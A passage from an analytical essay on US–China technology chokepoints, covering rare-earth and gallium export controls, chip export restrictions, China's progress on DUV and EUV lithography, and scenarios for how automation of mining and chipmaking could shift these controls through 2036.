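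But Camba gives too little weight to China's adaptation. He points out that Chinese restrictions led Washington to fund mines and magnet factories, but US restrictions have likewise led China to fund lithography and memory. He also argues that Chinese purchases pay for Nvidia's next designs and so keep China dependent, but Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed processors to China in late 2026.

### Other levers, restraint and the choice to sell

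China could retaliate by restricting exports of products other than minerals. The Commission reports that China makes roughly half of the world's printed circuit boards, which every server needs, and may supply as much as a quarter of the active ingredients in American medicines, directly or through India. The Commission also expects dependence on China for older types of chip to grow. Some of this retaliation may already be happening. OODA Loop's *China controls trade chokepoints beyond rare earths. It's squeezing them* relays a report that China has been restricting exports in several other industries.

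China would have more to lose from using these levers than from restricting rare earths. Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* describes rare earths as unique in how little Beijing loses by restricting them, and says it has far more at stake in batteries. Circuit boards earn Chinese companies tens of billions of dollars a year, so an export ban would put many Chinese people out of work, and withholding medicines would endanger patients. China might still do either in a serious crisis, but it would be less likely to do so over one new export rule, the kind of dispute in which rare earths have been most useful to it.

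Another objection is that mutual dependence keeps both governments cautious. The Carnegie Endowment calls this "mutually assured disruption", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If the United States no longer needed Chinese minerals, it might impose harsher chip controls, and China might respond in ways that are harder to reverse. The record only partly supports this objection. Dependence didn't stop either government from escalating in the autumn of 2025, but it probably helped bring them to a truce within weeks.

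A US government free of mineral pressure might still choose to sell the chips. McGuire attributes the H200 decision partly to a belief that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, which would be a reason to sell even if the US made all its own magnets.

Cheap extraction would therefore give the US government more options without determining which it chooses. The effect is probably largest for new rules that the government already wants but has postponed. It is smallest for sales that Nvidia has lobbied for.

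### How far China has got with its own machines

China has made the most progress with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before EUV. The best DUV machines are immersion models, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Li (2026) reported in July that China had started producing immersion machines for limited commercial use (*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*).

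*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the Chinese target at only five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. Chinese companies are much stronger in the machines that deposit and etch layers on a wafer. James reports that they outsell the American company KLA there, though this is easy to do because KLA mainly makes inspection equipment.

The leading Chinese DUV machine also isn't fully Chinese. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that SMIC and Huawei are testing it with projection lenses from Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Huawei is paying for much of the wider effort and persuading factories to try unproven machines. An analyst quoted in the report thinks China had been missing this kind of coordination among the thousands of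 suppliers and customers involved.

Chinese EUV is much further off. In October 2026 a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, presented a 15-watt light source. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines use sources of several hundred watts. If 500 watts is enough to expose 200 wafers an hour, 15 watts would expose about six.

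A separate project in Shenzhen has built a whole EUV prototype. The team has taken parts from older machines and bought others through middlemen, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, and it struggles to match Zeiss's mirrors. James reports that an EUV prototype existed by August 2026 but had made no chips.

Forecasts for a useful Chinese machine differ by a decade:

| Forecast | Date |
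|---|---|
| Huawei's reported aim, in an earlier CSIS account | Production in 2026, volume in 2027 |
| Official target for working chips | 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | 2030 |
| Experts interviewed in South Korea | Probably not before 2036 |

The second and third dates come from TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, and the last from Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. One of Jo's experts says China announced an older type of lithography machine a few years ago, and he has yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production. But outside experts have also underestimated China's progress. CSIS notes that few thought SMIC could reach 7 nanometres without EUV.

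China may also partly avoid the need for EUV. Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits made with older machines, a method it calls LogicFolding, and to use the method in AI processors from 2030. Epoch AI finds that US export rules don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Stacking is harder for AI processors than for phone chips because AI processors are larger and hotter. If 12% of large dies work, only about 1% of two-die stacks will work, unless the factory can test the dies before joining them.

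### Whether automation reaches mines or chip tools first

If AI and robots can run a mine and a refinery, they might also be able to build lithography machines, though the steps differ greatly in difficulty. The entries below are rough judgements, and the last column assumes today's methods.

| Step | Precision needed | Knowledge that is hard to write down | Main suppliers | Time to replace and qualify |
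|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless haulage | Centimetres to metres | Little | Several | Months |
| Gallium recovery | Parts per million | Some | Nearly all Chinese | 2–3 years |
| Rare-earth separation | 99.9% purity or better | Much | China and a few others | 3–7 years |
| High-grade magnets | Thousandths of a millimetre | Much | China and Japan | 5–10 years |
| HBM | Thousandths of a millimetre, across many layers | Much | Three companies outside China | 5 years or more |
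| Immersion DUV machines | A few nanometres | Very much | Two established companies | 10 years or more |
| EUV machines | Under a nanometre | Very much | One | 10–20 years |

By this comparison, automation is much further along in mining than in making EUV mirrors, since companies already run driverless trucks in mines but nobody has a robot factory that makes the mirrors.

Despite the physical precision lithography requires, AI could speed up Chinese lithography research before robots can build a refinery without human workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work, because cognitive work can be done entirely on a computer and people have left far more records of it. Designing a light source, simulating its optics and writing the control software are mostly cognitive work, while digging and hauling clay are mostly physical.

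Automation also helps the two industries in different ways. A germanium plant outside China mostly needs lower costs or a higher selling price. China's EUV project already has an almost unlimited budget, but its engineers lack knowledge and parts, so cheap labour would barely help them. AI that could work out why a mirror coating fails might help them a great deal.

But even very good AI would have to wait for experiments. If each round of experiments needs a full three-month wafer run and depends on the results of the one before, 20 rounds take five years. If AI halves the number of rounds and the factory shortens each one to six weeks, the total falls to 15 months. The work could go faster because many tests don't need a full run, or slower if a supplier makes a mistake.

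Companies will probably automate existing mines and refineries first, then use robots to build new refineries, and only later copy the best chipmaking tools. The delay between the last two steps could be a decade if automation improves slowly. It could be only a year or two if the robots depend on AI that is also excellent at engineering, because the same AI would help copy the chipmaking tools.

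### A permanent chokepoint, or extra time

Chatham House argues that the United States is wrong to treat chips as a permanent chokepoint. It says smugglers get around the controls, developers find ways to do more with less computing power, and countries benefit from AI by using it widely as well as by building the largest model. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model for far less than its US competitors charge. Chatham House would keep export controls but add other measures, such as compute thresholds, limits on how people can use powerful models, and checks on who rents cloud computing power.

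Smuggling weakens the controls less than this suggests, if the 6–10% estimate is about right. The efficiency argument is stronger. Better algorithms don't change the ratio between two countries' computing power, because both can use them, but they eventually let the country with less compute reach any fixed level of capability.

A developer with a twenty-fifth of a rival's compute must double its effective compute 4.6 times to do what the rival can do now, since 2^4.6 is about 25. The delay is 4.6 years if better algorithms and more chips together double effective compute every year, and 2.3 years if they double it every six months. China's actual delay would be shorter, because its developers also use imported, smuggled and rented chips.

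On this view the controls delay China, which is how CSIS defends them. CSIS thinks China can already gather enough chips in one place to match some of the largest American training clusters. But by 2030 one leading model might need millions of processors, and a mix of smuggled, older and domestic chips would no longer be enough. CSIS says the aim is to raise the cost of competing rather than create a perfect embargo.

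McGuire's figures suggest that a government could quickly lose that time by allowing chip sales. Three million H200s sold in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, and Epoch AI reports that the company failed to complete a training run on Huawei's processors and went back to Nvidia's.

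The United States and its allies can use a delay to build refineries while China uses it to work on lithography, so the same five years may weaken both sets of controls. Chatham House is probably right that chip controls won't last for ever, but the output figures for 2026 don't support the claim that they are failing now.

### Two scenarios

In the first scenario, automation cuts mining and refining costs by a quarter over the ten years to 2036, in China and elsewhere, but permits take as long as they do now. In the second, robots build most new factories from about 2030, and the number of robots doubles roughly every year, as Davidson and Hadshar think possible.

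| Control | Modest cost cuts to 2036 | Rapid robot-built industry |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Survive until about 2030, then weaken | Very important at first, then fade within years |
| Limits on chipmaking tools | EUV limits survive longest, DUV limits fade | Survive until China has a working copy |
| Tracking | Survives | Survives if governments register new factories |
| China's mineral controls | Fade for gallium, mostly survive for magnets | Short-lived but potentially very damaging |
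| Material monitoring | Too imprecise to be useful | Too imprecise to be useful |

If costs fell modestly, the gallium chokepoint would end mainly because governments pay for the Australian and Greek plants. The magnet chokepoint would last longer, because the plants planned so far would meet less than a third of demand outside China in 2035. A 25% cost cut would help those plants, but their Chinese competitors would benefit too. China could still threaten carmakers and weapons manufacturers for most of the decade.

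This limits how much cheap extraction would strengthen the chip controls. The benefit lasts only from the date when the United States can do without Chinese magnets to the date when China can do without ASML. If those dates are 2038 and 2035, there is no benefit. If stockpiles and redesigned motors move the first date to 2031, the benefit lasts four years. Action on magnets in the late 2020s would therefore do more for the chip controls than cheaper mines in the late 2030s.

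The chip controls would remain strong until about 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12–18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. After that, LogicFolding or a Chinese EUV machine could narrow the gap, regardless of the price of gallium.

In the rapid scenario, companies could build separation plants and magnet factories within a year or two of deciding to, if governments granted permits that quickly. China's mineral controls would then last about as long as its rivals' stockpiles. They could still do great harm if China used them early, while its rivals were trying to double their number of robots.

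Chip controls would matter most at the same early stage. The robots need AI to direct them, and AI engineers need processors to run on, so a country with little compute would begin the expansion later. But once it had one good lithography machine, it could make copies quickly. If China doubled its annual output of five DUV machines every year, it would be making 160 a year after five years, more than the 130 ASML makes now. EUV production would grow the same way but start later. A lead of a few years could still be decisive if the leading country used it to build an economy many times larger.

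Tracking would become harder as fabs multiplied, because officials would have more than a handful of sites to watch. But tracking doesn't depend on one company's monopoly, and large data centres would still need buildings and electricity. Governments could require every new fab to register and to give each processor an identity before it leaves the factory. They would have to agree on this while there were still few fabs to inspect, and China would have to take part, because by then it could make the chips itself.
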